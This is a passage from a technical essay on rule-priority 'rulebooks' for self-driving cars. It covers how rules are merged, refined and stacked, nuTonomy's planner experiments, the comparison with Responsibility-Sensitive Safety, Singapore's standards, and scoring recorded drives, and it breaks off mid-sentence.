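| Trajectory | Shortfall | Intrusion | Sum, $w = 0.5$ | Sum, $w = 2$ | Sum of squares |
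|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Cross by 30 cm | 20 | 30 | 35 | 80 | 1,300 |
| Cross by 50 cm | 0 | 50 | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |

All three are optimal as long as the two rules stay separate. A strict priority for clearance selects the widest crossing, and a strict priority for lane keeping keeps the car in its lane. The weighted sums select the same two extremes. Each centimetre over the line adds exactly one centimetre of clearance, so unless the weight is exactly 1, the total keeps improving all the way to one extreme. Adding the squares of the two scores, which the definition also allows, selects the compromise, because a large violation then counts for more than two moderate ones. The engineer therefore has to choose the shape of the combining function as well as the weight.

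Merging rules also makes the units of their scores matter, which they don't when the rules are separate. If an engineer then switches the clearance score from metres to centimetres without adjusting its weight, clearance counts a hundred times more relative to lane keeping.

Two rules cannot be merged this way if one has strict priority over the other. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, a trajectory with scores of 0 and 5 on the two rules is strictly better than one with scores of 1 and 0. The sums are 5 and 1, so merging the rules would reverse the preference.

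### Equal rank in later papers

Wongpiromsarn's 2026 paper is not the only one to treat equal rank as if it implied a way of adding up violations. The choice of method matters, as two invented drives show. Drive P passes 30 cm too close to a vehicle on its left and leaves enough room on the right. Drive Q passes 15 cm too close on the left and 20 cm too close on the right. Left and right clearance have equal rank, and no other rule separates the drives.

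| How the equal-ranked rules combine | P | Q | Better drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 definition, no merger | 30 and 0 | 15 and 20 | incomparable |
| Sum with equal weights | 30 | 35 | P |
| Largest violation | 30 | 20 | Q |
| Count of broken rules | 1 | 2 | P |

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) groups rules of equal priority into classes and ranks the classes. If the highest-priority rules that two trajectories break are in the same class, the trajectory with the smaller maximum violation score is preferred. This is neither the Pareto order nor a weighted sum. It also fails the 2019 condition for a merger, because the maximum does not always increase when one of its inputs does. For example, a trajectory with shortfalls of 30 and 0 cm ties with one of 30 and 10 cm, although the first is strictly better under the original rules. If a rulebook replaced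 the two rules with their maximum, a lower-priority comfort rule could then make the second trajectory preferable.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, uses an "error value" to measure how badly a drive violates a whole rulebook. Each rule has a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules with lower priority, and the error value is the sum of the weights of the rules the drive breaks. In the paper's four-rule example the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a drive that collides and also violates right-hand clearance scores 9. With these weights, breaking one rule adds more to the error value than breaking every rule below it. The two bottom rules have equal weight, so a drive that breaks only one of them ties with a drive that breaks only the other, whereas under the rulebook these drives are incomparable.

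Lercher and colleagues describe rules with no stated priority as non-compensatory, meaning that a gain on one cannot offset a loss on the other. They think a law that doesn't state a priority should be read this way. Trade-offs arise only when an operator merges rules for its own vessel.

### Rule augmentation

Rule augmentation adds one rule that ranks strictly below every existing rule. In the obstacle example, a rule on travel time could go below path length. Adding it would not change any existing strict preference, because any two trajectories with a strict preference between them already differ on some higher rule.

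Augmentation can break ties. Two versions of $c$ that differ only in travel time are equivalent under the four original rules, but once the travel-time rule is added, the slower version is no longer at least as good as the faster one. Augmentation therefore preserves strict preferences but not the weaker relation "at least as good as". Priority refinement and aggregation preserve both.

Successive augmentations also rank the new rules against each other, because the definition requires each new rule to go below all existing ones. A company that adds a noise rule and then a fuel rule has ranked noise above fuel. To leave the two unranked, it has to add them in one step. The 2019 proof allows this because it covers any number of new rules, provided they are all below the old ones.

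### Why strict preferences survive

Censi and colleagues prove these results by describing a change to a rulebook as a map $\phi$ that sends each old rule to a rule of the new rulebook. For priority refinement, the map sends every rule to itself. For aggregation, it sends the two original rules to their replacement and every other rule to itself. They call such a map an embedding if it satisfies two conditions:

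1. It respects priorities. If $r$ is at least as high as $s$, then $\phi(r)$ is at least as high as $\phi(s)$, and if $r$ is strictly above $s$, then $\phi(r)$ is strictly above $\phi(s)$.
2. The score on each new rule depends only on the scores of the old rules that map to it, and it rises strictly with each of them.

The main theorem concerns embeddings in which every rule of the new rulebook corresponds to at least one rule of the old one. If $x$ was at least as good as $y$ under the old rulebook, it remains so under the new one, and the same holds if $x$ was strictly better.

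To see why, suppose $x$ was at least as good as $y$ under the old rulebook, and take any new rule $u$ on which $x$ is worse. By the second condition, $x$ is also worse on at least one of the old rules that $\phi$ maps to $u$. Since $x$ was at least as good as $y$, it was better on some old rule $r'$ strictly above that one. By the first condition, $\phi(r')$ ranks strictly above $u$. If $x$ is also better on $\phi(r')$, that rule compensates for $u$.

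If $x$ is not better on $\phi(r')$, then a merger has cancelled out its advantage on $r'$, so $x$ must be worse on another old rule that was merged into $\phi(r')$. The same argument applied to that rule leads to a new rule that ranks strictly higher. The rulebook is finite, so repeating the argument must end at a new rule above $u$ on which $x$ is better.

If $x$ was strictly better than $y$, it had a lower score on some old rule. The same climb, started from that rule, ends at a new rule on which $x$ is better, so $x$ and $y$ cannot have become equivalent.

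This theorem does not cover augmentation, because no old rule maps to the added one. A second theorem does, for embeddings in which every rule that the map does not reach ranks strictly below every rule that it does. Suppose $x$ was strictly better than $y$. Wherever $x$ is worse on an old rule, it is better on a higher old rule, as before. Wherever $x$ is worse on an added rule, it is better on at least one old rule, which ranks above the added one. So each operation preserves every strict preference, and so does any sequence of them.

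The two conditions are more permissive than the 2019 definition of aggregation, which applies only to rules of equal rank. An embedding can also map two incomparable rules to the same replacement. Lercher and colleagues define the operation this way, with the combined rule inheriting the priorities of both originals. But two rules with a strict priority between them cannot share a replacement, because the first condition would require the replacement to rank strictly above itself.

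### Adding a rule anywhere else

Adding a rule anywhere but the bottom of a rulebook can change or erase existing preferences. Suppose an engineer wants to add a comfort rule to the obstacle example, scoring each trajectory by its greatest sideways acceleration. Trajectory $a$ stops behind the obstacle without steering and scores 0 m/s². Trajectory $b$ scores 1, the sharply swerving $c$ scores 3, and the longer, smoother $d$ scores 2. Before the rule was added, $c$ was strictly better than both $d$ and $a$.

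| Position of the comfort rule | $c$ and $d$ | $c$ and $a$ | Optimal trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below all four rules | $c$ is better | $c$ is better | $b$, $c$ |
| Beside path length, below the rest | incomparable | $c$ is better | $b$, $c$, $d$ |
| Just above path length | $d$ is better | $c$ is better | $b$, $d$ |
| Unranked against all four rules | incomparable | incomparable | $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ |
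| Above all four rules | $d$ is better | $a$ is better | $a$ |

If the comfort rule is placed at the top, it decides every pair of trajectories that differ on it, regardless of the other rules. All four strict preferences are reversed, and the car's best option is to stop behind the obstacle and stay there. Placed just above path length, the rule does less harm, but it still reverses the preference between $c$ and $d$, which tie on every rule above it.

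Leaving the new comfort rule unranked adds no priority that anyone could object to, but it means that neither the comfort rule nor the blockage rule has priority over the other. Trajectory $a$ is the smoothest of the four, so no other trajectory ranks above it, and a car that never gets past the obstacle now complies with the specification.

Adding a sideways acceleration rule beside path length only makes $c$ and $d$ incomparable where $c$ was preferred before, but later merging the two rules can reverse that preference. If $c$ is 40 m long and $d$ is 42 m, and the engineer combines the rules as path length plus $w$ times sideways acceleration, $c$ scores $40 + 3w$ and $d$ scores $42 + 2w$. For weights below 2, $c$ is better, at 2 they tie, and above 2, $d$ is better. The merger is still a legitimate refinement of the five-rule book, because adding the rule had already removed the preference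 for $c$.

Splitting an existing rule into finer ones is risky for a similar reason. Suppose a base rulebook has one collision rule that adds up the energy transferred to pedestrians and to vehicles. Transferring 10 kJ to a pedestrian is then strictly better than transferring 40 kJ to a parked van. If a regulator later splits this rule in two and ranks pedestrians first, the preference reverses. If there had been separate, unranked rules for the two kinds of collision from the start, the outcomes would have been incomparable, and ranking pedestrians first would have been an ordinary priority refinement.

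Lercher and colleagues build their legal rules this way. Each ship has a separate score for each other ship it meets, and a guideline puts those scores into groups such as "collision". Regulators can later divide a group by type of vessel and rank the parts, which the paper calls injection. The result is a refinement if every score in the group belongs to at least one part. Otherwise the rulebook loses the scores left out and any preferences that depended on them.

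### Combining a shared rulebook with a regional one

Traffic regulations in different countries have much in common, so Censi and colleagues suggest writing a base rulebook once and adapting it to each place. They imagine an international rulebook for rules that hold everywhere and regional rulebooks for local rules. The 2021 paper on rule-based evaluation also presents the three operations as the way to make a rulebook more precise for a jurisdiction.

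The safe way to combine two complete rulebooks is to rank every rule of one strictly above every rule of the other. Lercher and colleagues prove that the result refines the upper rulebook, which also follows from the 2019 theorem on augmentation. The lower rulebook's preferences are guaranteed to hold only between trajectories that tie on every rule of the upper one.

Such ties can be very rare. If the base ends with a path-length rule, routes of 200.0 m and 200.1 m no longer tie, and the regional rulebook cannot influence the choice between them. Regional rules have an effect only if the rules above them often give equal scores, as a collision rule does by giving zero to every trajectory without a collision. Lercher and colleagues design their legal scores with this in mind. Each score measures how badly a ship breaks a rule but is the same for all compliant behaviour, which leaves the operator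 free to pursue its own goals within the law.

Combining the two rulebooks with no priorities between them is unsafe. One trajectory is strictly better than another only if it is at least as good under both rulebooks and strictly better under at least one, so a preference in one rulebook can be lost because of the other. The unranked comfort rule was a small example of this, a regional rulebook with a single rule that left all four trajectories optimal. A union also causes problems if the rulebooks overlap. If the base ranks lane keeping above progress and the region ranks them the other way round, the union gives the two rules equal rank, and both rulebooks lose a strict priority.

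### Which side of the road

Censi and colleagues give which side of the road to drive on as an example of a regional rule. Stacking would put this rule below the whole international rulebook, where it would not work.

If a keep-left rule for Singapore is added to the obstacle rulebook below path length, the car can end up driving on the wrong side of the road. Suppose it leaves a car park at the end of an empty road, where it can enter either lane without crossing a line, and the road then bends 90 degrees to the right. The oncoming lane is on the inside of the bend, so if the lane centres are 3.5 m apart, it is $3.5 \times \pi/2 \approx 5.5$ m shorter. Both routes score zero on blockage, lane keeping and clearance, so the car takes the oncoming lane because it is shorter.

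A comfort rule in the base would cause similar trouble. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. If the keep-left rule ranked below comfort, a car would do this whenever the oncoming lane offered a smoother ride and no higher rule prevented it. Their baseline ordering puts staying on the correct side of the road in the second-highest group of rules, below the safety-critical ones and above progress and comfort.

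The keep-left rule therefore has to rank above path length and comfort. If the base already contains those two rules, keep-left enters in the middle, which can change existing strict preferences, as the comfort table shows, so the base must leave them out. It can contain blockage, lane keeping and clearance. The region can then add keep-left below these, and the region or the manufacturer can add path length and comfort below keep-left. Each step is an augmentation, so it preserves the strict preferences that existed before it.

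Removing path length weakens the base, because $c$ and $d$ become equivalent under it and each region has to restore the preference for the shorter one. Clearance may have to be removed as well. If Singapore decides that a car should not enter the oncoming lane merely to give a parked vehicle more room, keep-left has to rank above clearance, which is impossible if the base already contains clearance. In general, the base can include only rules that no region will ever want to rank below one of its own.

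Lercher and colleagues suggest using stacking the opposite way, with generally applicable rules below jurisdiction-specific ones. The guarantee then protects the regional rulebook instead of the shared one. A single stack still doesn't work for the rule about which side of the road to drive on, because a car would hit a pedestrian rather than cross to the wrong side. The general rules have to be split, with safety rules above the regional layer and convenience rules below it.

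Another solution is to write the rule once and leave the side as a parameter. The version by Chang and colleagues takes the correct and incorrect sides of the road as inputs and scores the area of the car on the incorrect side, added up over time. The same formula, with the same priority, then works in both Boston and Singapore. This avoids moving rules, but the base is not a usable ranking until someone sets the parameter. If the rule scores zero everywhere until then, path length favours the inside of the bend, and setting the parameter to "left" reverses that preference. The international rulebook is therefore a template, and the preservation theorems apply only once each region has completed it.

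Some local differences reverse a priority, which refinement cannot do. Chang and colleagues give the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above road compliance so that it can drive against the flow of traffic. They also let an algorithm learn the order of rule groups from human judgements by swapping groups, which also discards old priorities. A base rulebook for both ambulances and taxis has to leave progress and road compliance unranked. Until an operator adds the missing priority, a taxi that drives against traffic to save time is as acceptable under that rulebook as one that waits.

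## 2019: what nuTonomy's experiments and production claims showed

The examples so far involved a few trajectories that could be compared by hand. Censi and colleagues also gave several rulebooks to nuTonomy's planner, which had to find the best trajectory itself. They report what it planned in three situations. The platform was the company's research car, a Renault Zoe, and they assumed left-hand traffic, as in Singapore.

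### An unavoidable collision

In the first experiment, the engineers gave the planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, both approaching at 1.0 m/s. One was correctly in the opposite lane, and the other was driving the wrong way in the car's own lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), and the engineers limited its braking to 3.5 m/s².

A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop:

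$$\frac{9.5^2}{2 \times 3.5} \approx 12.9 \text{ m}$$

The car therefore could not stop within 12 m even if the other vehicles stood still. Because they keep moving towards it, the car hits the one in its lane after about 1.5 seconds, while still travelling at about 4.1 m/s. The collision is unavoidable only because of the braking limit. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would stop within 6.5 m.

The planner scored each collision by the car's expected forward speed at impact, assuming the hardest braking allowed. In the first rulebook, a single rule covered all collisions. The car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more distance to slow down. For the second rulebook, the engineers split the rule in two and gave avoiding at-fault collisions priority over avoiding collisions caused by a third party. The car then stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving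 the wrong way.

The paper does not give the impact speeds. If swerving adds one metre of braking distance, the car hits at about 3.4 m/s instead of 4.1 m/s, and the scores are:

| Trajectory | Single collision rule | At-fault rule | Third-party rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 4.1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Swerve | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |

Under the single rule, swerving is preferred because its score of 3.4 is lower than the 4.1 for staying in the lane. Under the split rules, the at-fault rule takes priority, and staying in the lane is preferred because it scores 0 on that rule. Splitting a rule can therefore reverse a preference, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian and the van.

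Because the priority is strict, the difference in severity between the two collisions has no effect. If staying in the lane meant a collision at 15 m/s and swerving meant a bump at 1 m/s, the planner would still stay in the lane. A designer who objects to that could rank a rule about harm to people above both collision rules. Fault would then matter only when outcomes were equally harmful, which would be rare unless the harm score were coarse.

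The score is also crude, because it counts only the car's own speed. Hitting an oncoming vehicle travelling at 50 km/h scores the same as hitting a parked one. This made no difference in the experiment, where both vehicles moved at the same speed, but it would on a real road.

### The comparison with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Censi and colleagues write that their at-fault example "fully captures" the concept of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS, which turns five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, into formulas for the distance road users must keep and how they must respond when that distance becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everyone responds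 properly. Under RSS, a road user who does not respond properly is responsible for a resulting collision.

The at-fault example has the same aim of not causing a collision, but it assumes that fault is already known. In the experiment, fault seems obvious because one vehicle is driving the wrong way. In the paper's written version, the car is going too fast to stop for an obstacle in its lane. If that obstacle is a stationary vehicle that was in plain view, the car is probably at fault for hitting it. Both trajectories then break the at-fault rule, and the planner would again choose the one with the lower impact speed.

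RSS settles such cases by calculation. Suppose a car travelling at 9.5 m/s takes half a second to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 3.5 m/s². The RSS formula requires it to stay about 21 m behind a stationary vehicle. If the car was closer than that and did not brake as required, it is responsible for the collision. When vehicles meet head-on, RSS requires both to brake, and the one on the wrong side to brake harder. It also requires caution where visibility is limited. On a real road, a vehicle that suddenly appears 12 m ahead has usually been hidden by something, and a car that approached at 9.5 m/s might share the blame.

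The example also lacks RSS's proof that no collisions occur if everyone complies. RSS limits how a car may accelerate once a situation becomes dangerous, whereas a rulebook ranks complete outcomes. Ranking at-fault collisions first does not by itself stop a car from following too closely, since a car that does so without crashing has not violated the collision rule.

The fifth rule of RSS does have a close counterpart. It says that a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so, and Mobileye applies it to sudden dangers that a car can escape only by breaking a rule of the road. The third-party rule similarly makes the car avoid other people's collisions when it can do so without being at fault, and in the earlier double-line example the collision rule outranks the rule against crossing the line.

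"Fully captures" is therefore too strong, though a rulebook could include RSS. A realization contains the motion of every road user, so an engineer could write a highest-priority rule that measures how far the car departed from the response RSS requires. The rulebook would also supply a way to resolve conflicts among traffic laws or other requirements, which RSS lacks according to Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2021) in *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*.

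### Overtaking a stationary vehicle

The second experiment used the four rules of the obstacle example. Blockage was at the top and path length at the bottom, and the engineers tried both orders of clearance and lane keeping between them. They replaced the yes-or-no clearance score with a graded one:

$$\kappa(x) = \max(0,\ C_0 - l_x)$$

Here $l_x$ is the smallest sideways distance between the trajectory and the stationary vehicle, and $C_0$ is the distance the car should keep. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary and left enough room. When lane keeping ranked higher, the whole car stayed inside the lane but passed too close.

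The graded score matters most in the second case. Suppose the car should keep 1 m away, is 1.7 m wide, and has 2.3 m of free lane beside the stationary vehicle. It cannot achieve full clearance without crossing the line. Under a yes-or-no score, every path inside the lane would violate the clearance rule equally, and path length would draw the car towards the vehicle. Under the graded score, it moves over as far as the lane allows:

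| Higher priority | Gap to the stationary vehicle | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 1.0 m | 0.4 m |
| Lane keeping | 0.6 m | 0 m |

If only 1.75 m of the lane is free, the lane-keeping order sends the car past with a gap of 5 cm. None of the four rules depends on speed, so nothing in this rulebook makes the car slow down as it passes.

Without the blockage rule, the car might never pass. Collin and colleagues, who worked for the joint venture of Hyundai and Aptiv, describe a rulebook that ranks clearance first, lane keeping second and reaching the goal last. If the lane is too narrow to pass a parked car with full clearance, the best trajectory under this rulebook stops behind the car and stays there. They call this a logical consequence of the specification and write that anyone who dislikes it should change the priorities or the scores, for example by requiring less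 clearance at low speed.

### Changing lanes before an intersection

In the third experiment, the car had to turn left at an intersection and needed to be in the left lane beforehand. A stationary vehicle prevented it from changing lanes at a suitable distance from the intersection. One rule scored how late the lane change came:

$$\zeta(x) = \max(0,\ D - d(x))$$

Here $d(x)$ is the distance to the intersection where the trajectory crosses the lane boundary, and a lane change further away than $D$ scores zero. A second rule, $\tau$, scored turning by adding up the difference between the car's heading and the direction of the lane. The two rules had equal rank. The engineers used the aggregation operation to merge them into $\zeta + c\,\tau$ and ranked the result below blockage.

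Planning with $c = 0$ and with a positive $c$ produced two different trajectories. At $c = 0$ only the distance to the intersection counts, so the formula favours moving across as soon as the stationary vehicle allows, however sharply the car has to turn. A positive $c$ also penalizes turning. Strictly, $c = 0$ is not a permitted merger, because the combined score must increase with both original scores.

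The paper does not state the positive value or how the engineers chose it. An invented example shows that the choice is not simple. Let $D$ be 80 m and the lanes 3.5 m wide, and suppose the car can start moving across 50 m before the intersection, along a straight diagonal at either 30 degrees or 5 degrees to the lane. If the turning rule adds up the angle in radians over each metre travelled, the scores are:

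| Angle | Crosses the boundary | $\zeta$ | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 47 m before the intersection | 33 | 3.67 |
| 5° | 30 m before the intersection | 50 | 3.50 |

The turning scores are almost equal because the gentler diagonal's extra length nearly cancels its smaller angle. The planner prefers the gentle lane change only if $c$ is above roughly 100. Measuring the angle in degrees instead lowers the threshold to below 2.

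### What the three runs establish

The runs show that nuTonomy had a planner that could take a rulebook as input and whose choices changed as the definition predicts. An engineer could reverse the overtaking decision by swapping the priorities of two rules and know exactly why it had changed.

The experiments are illustrations and do not measure performance. Each uses one constructed situation and at most four rules. Censi and colleagues report no collision rates, computing times or tests in traffic, and they do not compare the planner with others. With suitable weights, an ordinary cost function could have produced the same trajectories in each situation, so the experiments give no evidence that a car with a rulebook drives better than one without. They also do not show whether people agree with the rankings, which researchers later began to test with human raters.

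### Fifteen rules in use, two hundred estimated

Censi and colleagues acknowledge that a short paper can hardly convey how well the formalism scales. They report that the rulebooks in nuTonomy's production code for level 4 autonomy (driving without human help under limited conditions) had about 15 rules. They estimate that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ordered priority groups, including rules for rare cases, such as "do not scare farm animals".

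Grouping the rules would greatly reduce the number of priorities to decide. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, and any pair might need a priority. If the rules fall into twelve groups of similar size and the groups have a fixed order, that order settles all but about 1,600 pairs. The remaining pairs are within groups, and their priorities can be left open where they aren't needed.

The paper does not explain the figure of 200 rules, and the number of rules is probably not the hardest part. *Behaviour Description Database for AVs in Singapore* (2023) brings together Singapore's guidelines for automated vehicles and its driving code for humans. Its compilers had difficulty identifying conflicts and gaps without going through particular situations. Collin and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the time and resources needed to agree on the rules and their priorities.

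Outsiders cannot check the production figures. The paper says that planning with a fully ranked rulebook is, in a nutshell, how nuTonomy's cars work. The evidence that rulebooks ran in production is this statement by the company, and the paper does not include the rules themselves. A footnote says that the functionality described does not necessarily represent current or future products, that the scenarios are simplified, and that the examples illustrate the philosophy but are "not the precise specification we use". It also says that the paper glosses over the extensive verification and validation that safety-critical rules need.

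### Regulators at the top, manufacturers below

Censi and colleagues conclude that engineers should not decide the most important priorities. They want national and global regulations, developed after an informed public debate, to set some of the rules and priorities, especially those on safety and liability. Everything else would be an "implementation detail" that could differ between manufacturers. In their example of an automated taxi, the highest-priority rules protect human safety and have explicit formulas. The lowest-priority rules cover comfort and progress, and developers learn some of them from observed driving.

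They treat only human safety's place at the top as beyond discussion. Another version of the paper also fixes comfort and service level at the bottom. The difference affects how much a regulator would have to decide, since some operators, such as an ambulance service, may want progress to rank higher.

Refinement makes this division workable in principle, but the regulator would have to fix more than the order of the rules. In the collision experiment, the result depended on whether one rule or two covered collisions, and on which collisions counted as the car's fault. If a law ranked at-fault collisions first but let each company define fault, two cars in the same situation could hit different vehicles and both comply. The researchers also want the public to make choices like the one in that experiment, which ranked fault ahead of impact speed.

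The proposal would also suit Aptiv, which owned nuTonomy. Aptiv suggested that its rulebook structure could guide public officials, while "driving style" would vary by manufacturer. On the same page, it claimed that no other approach prioritizes rules as rigorously, so it was asking regulators to adopt a format in which it believed it led. Mobileye's researchers similarly wanted regulators to set the parameters of RSS, such as response times and braking rates, because those numbers determine what drivers may assume about one another. For instance, if a car must assume that the vehicle ahead could brake infinitely hard, it has to treat that vehicle as standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible.

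Singapore has partly carried out the regulator's half of the proposal. In January 2019 it published TR 68, a set of provisional national standards for automated vehicles written by working groups from industry, research and government (Land Transport Authority, 2019). Collin and colleagues report that the part on driving behaviour acknowledges "dilemmas" between conflicting rules and advises a minimum-violation policy based on a hierarchy of rules. The official overview of the 2021 edition, Singapore Standards' *TR 68-1:2021*, uses the word "rulebook" for a set of rules that would apply in a conflict. However, it proposes that such a set be developed and then refined over time, so the standard endorses the idea but does not yet fix the top of the hierarchy.

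TR 68 is also a technical reference, not a statute. From 4 May to 30 June 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Transport consulted on a proposed law for automated vehicles, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MOT seeks comments on proposed legislative framework for safe deployment* (2026). The law would build on the existing regulatory sandbox, under which companies run trials.

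## From 2020: judging recorded and simulated driving with a rulebook

A rulebook ranks complete outcomes using only what an outside observer can measure, so engineers can apply it to a past drive, whatever software produced it. From 2020, researchers proposed rulebooks as specifications for safety engineers, used them to score drives, and compared the results with people's judgments.

### A specification for safety engineers

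Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2020) proposed using a rulebook as the specification in the safety process of ISO/PAS 21448, a guidance document for road vehicles. The document covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm that occurs even though nothing in the car has broken. For example, a car with working sensors, computers and brakes can still pass too close to a cyclist because its designers chose too small a distance. The car must therefore also perform well in many different situations.

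The process starts with a functional specification, which describes what the car is meant to do. Traffic law is a poor specification because in many countries it sets numbers only for a few situations, such as braking distances. ISO 21448, the later version of the document, requires developers to look for hazards that the specification itself causes. But Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* that it does not define how to specify behaviour.

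Collin and colleagues propose the rulebook as a description of what the car's planner should achieve. In their earlier example, a car stops permanently behind a parked vehicle because clearance and lane keeping rank above reaching the goal. This is a SOTIF problem because every component works and the car follows the rulebook exactly. An engineer can find the flaw by reading the priorities before the car drives.

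The paper presents verification and validation as potential uses and does not report a completed safety case. Verification checks whether the car meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification describes the right behaviour. With a rulebook, verification requires scores, while validation requires some outside standard, such as human judgement.

### From one moment to a whole drive

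Scoring a drive against a rule about pedestrians requires combining many moments and many people into one number. Xiao and colleagues do this in three steps. They call each thing a rule applies to, such as one pedestrian, an instance. Every rule has an instantaneous score for one instance at one moment, an instance score for that instance over the whole drive, and a total score over all instances. All three scores lie between 0 and 1.

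Their rule on clearance from pedestrians requires a larger gap at higher speed. If $g_i(t)$ is the gap between the car and pedestrian $i$ at time $t$, and $v(t)$ is the car's speed, the instantaneous score is

$$\varrho_i(t) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{d + \eta\, v(t) - g_i(t)}{d + \eta\, v_{\max}}\right)^2$$

The numerator is the shortfall from the required gap, which consists of a fixed distance $d$ plus an amount that grows with speed at a rate $\eta$. The denominator is the gap that the rule would require at the car's top speed, $v_{\max}$. The instance score is the worst moment, and the total is the square root of the average over all $n$ pedestrians:

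$$\rho_i = \max_t \varrho_i(t), \qquad P = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i}$$

Suppose $d$ is 1 m, $\eta$ is 0.1 m for every metre per second, and the top speed is 30 m/s, so the denominator is 4 m. These values are invented, since the engineers set theirs from experience. A car passes two pedestrians, and three moments matter for the first:

| Moment | Speed | Required gap | Actual gap | Shortfall | Shortfall ÷ 4 m | Squared |
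|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 10 m/s | 2.0 m | 2.4 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alongside | 10 m/s | 2.0 m | 1.2 m | 0.8 m | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Braking late | 5 m/s | 1.5 m | 1.1 m | 0.4 m | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The first pedestrian's instance score is the largest of the three, 0.04. The car always leaves the second pedestrian enough room, so their score is 0. The total is $\sqrt{(0.04 + 0)/2} \approx 0.14$.

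The third moment has the smallest gap but a lower score than the second, because the car has slowed down. Unlike the rules in the 2019 overtaking experiment, this formula rewards slowing down.

Because the score is averaged over pedestrians, a close pass scores better on a crowded street than on a quiet one. Without the second pedestrian, the same behaviour towards the first would have scored 0.2. Dividing by $n$ doesn't change the ranking of two trajectories through the same scene, since they have the same pedestrians, but it does affect comparisons between drives on different streets.

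The length of a recording has a similar effect on some rules. For clearance from moving vehicles, Xiao and colleagues average the instantaneous scores over time instead of taking the worst. Suppose the car has one moving vehicle beside it and falls short of the side clearance by 60% of the scale for one second. The rule averages front, left and right, so the score for that second is $0.36/3 = 0.12$. The total is about 0.11 in a ten-second recording and about 0.05 in a forty-second one.

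For rules of equal rank, the method prefers the trajectory with the smaller maximum score, so it scales every score to the same range to make them comparable. The choice of scale can then decide the outcome. Suppose lane keeping and the speed limit have equal rank, one trajectory scores 0.15 on lane keeping, and another drives 6 m/s over the limit throughout. The speed score is the excess divided by the car's top speed. If the top speed is 30 m/s, the speeding trajectory scores 0.2 and loses, but if it is 60 m/s, the same trajectory scores 0.1 and wins, even though the car's top speed has no bearing on either violation.

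Two of the formulas also need checking. The gap in the clearance formula becomes negative when the car overlaps a pedestrian, so a 0.5 m overlap at top speed scores $(4.5/4)^2 \approx 1.27$ in the example, which is outside the stated range. The formula for smooth driving, as printed, subtracts the car's acceleration from the permitted maximum instead of the other way round, so it penalizes gentle driving and gives harsh braking a score of zero.

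### Passing or failing a drive

Xiao and colleagues judge a finished drive by searching for a better one. If the drive broke no rule, it passes. Otherwise, a controller that gives up lower-priority rules first looks for a trajectory from the same starting point that the rulebook prefers. The drive fails if the controller finds one.

They drew three trajectories by hand, each through a street scene with a moving vehicle, parked vehicles and pedestrians. All three failed:

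| Scene | Violations of the drawn trajectory | Violations of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum speed 0.682 | Minimum speed 0.539 |
| 2 | Pedestrian clearance 0.01, lane keeping 0.23, moving-vehicle clearance 0.22 | Lane keeping 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
| 3 | Lane keeping 0.025, moving-vehicle clearance 0.01 | Lane keeping 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

The third verdict follows from strict priority. The drawn trajectory passed a moving vehicle slightly too closely. The alternative kept full clearance but drove far below the minimum speed and crossed the lane boundary slightly more. The alternative is ranked better because clearance has priority over both lane keeping and minimum speed.

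In that scene, the controller following the rulebook initially stopped behind the parked vehicle, which broke only the minimum-speed rule. The researchers called this undesirable and relaxed lane keeping by hand so the car could pass. They suggest adding a rule about reaching the goal, ranked above lane keeping and below the drivable area and the maximum speed. Without such a rule, a driver who overtakes would fail the test because the car could have stayed where it was.

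A pass means only that the search found no better alternative, so one may still exist. Xiao and colleagues note that a drive would fail even if the alternative were only marginally better, which could make the failure rate undesirably high. They propose a "Provisional Pass" that leads to further investigation.

The test is stricter still because the search uses the positions of every vehicle and pedestrian throughout the scene, whereas a car on the road has only what its sensors have detected. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, the longer version of the work, compares the two cases. In a variant of the first scene, a controller that could sense 20 m ahead scored 0.6219 on minimum speed, where lower is better, and one with full knowledge scored 0.4410. In a variant of the second scene, the scores were 0.7221 and 0.5280. The test would therefore fail a car that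 had driven as well as its sensors allowed. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to local information, though the two controllers also used different optimization methods. To judge the car's decisions fairly, an examiner would have to limit the search to what the car could have known.

### What people prefer

These tests assume the rulebook is right. In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), a study published by Motional, Helou, Dusi and colleagues compared a rulebook with human judgement. They created 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and asked people which of two drives through the same scenario they preferred. They wrote their rulebook by hand, without using these answers, and compared its choices with those of several machine-learning models. They made the dataset public.

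Each entry in the dataset records how many people preferred each drive of a pair. In one entry that Chang and colleagues reproduce, eight people preferred the first drive and two the second. That scenario has eleven drives, labelled a to k, and so 55 possible pairs. To turn the votes into one preference per pair, both groups of researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each drive a strength $s$ and sets the probability that people prefer $x$ to $y$ at

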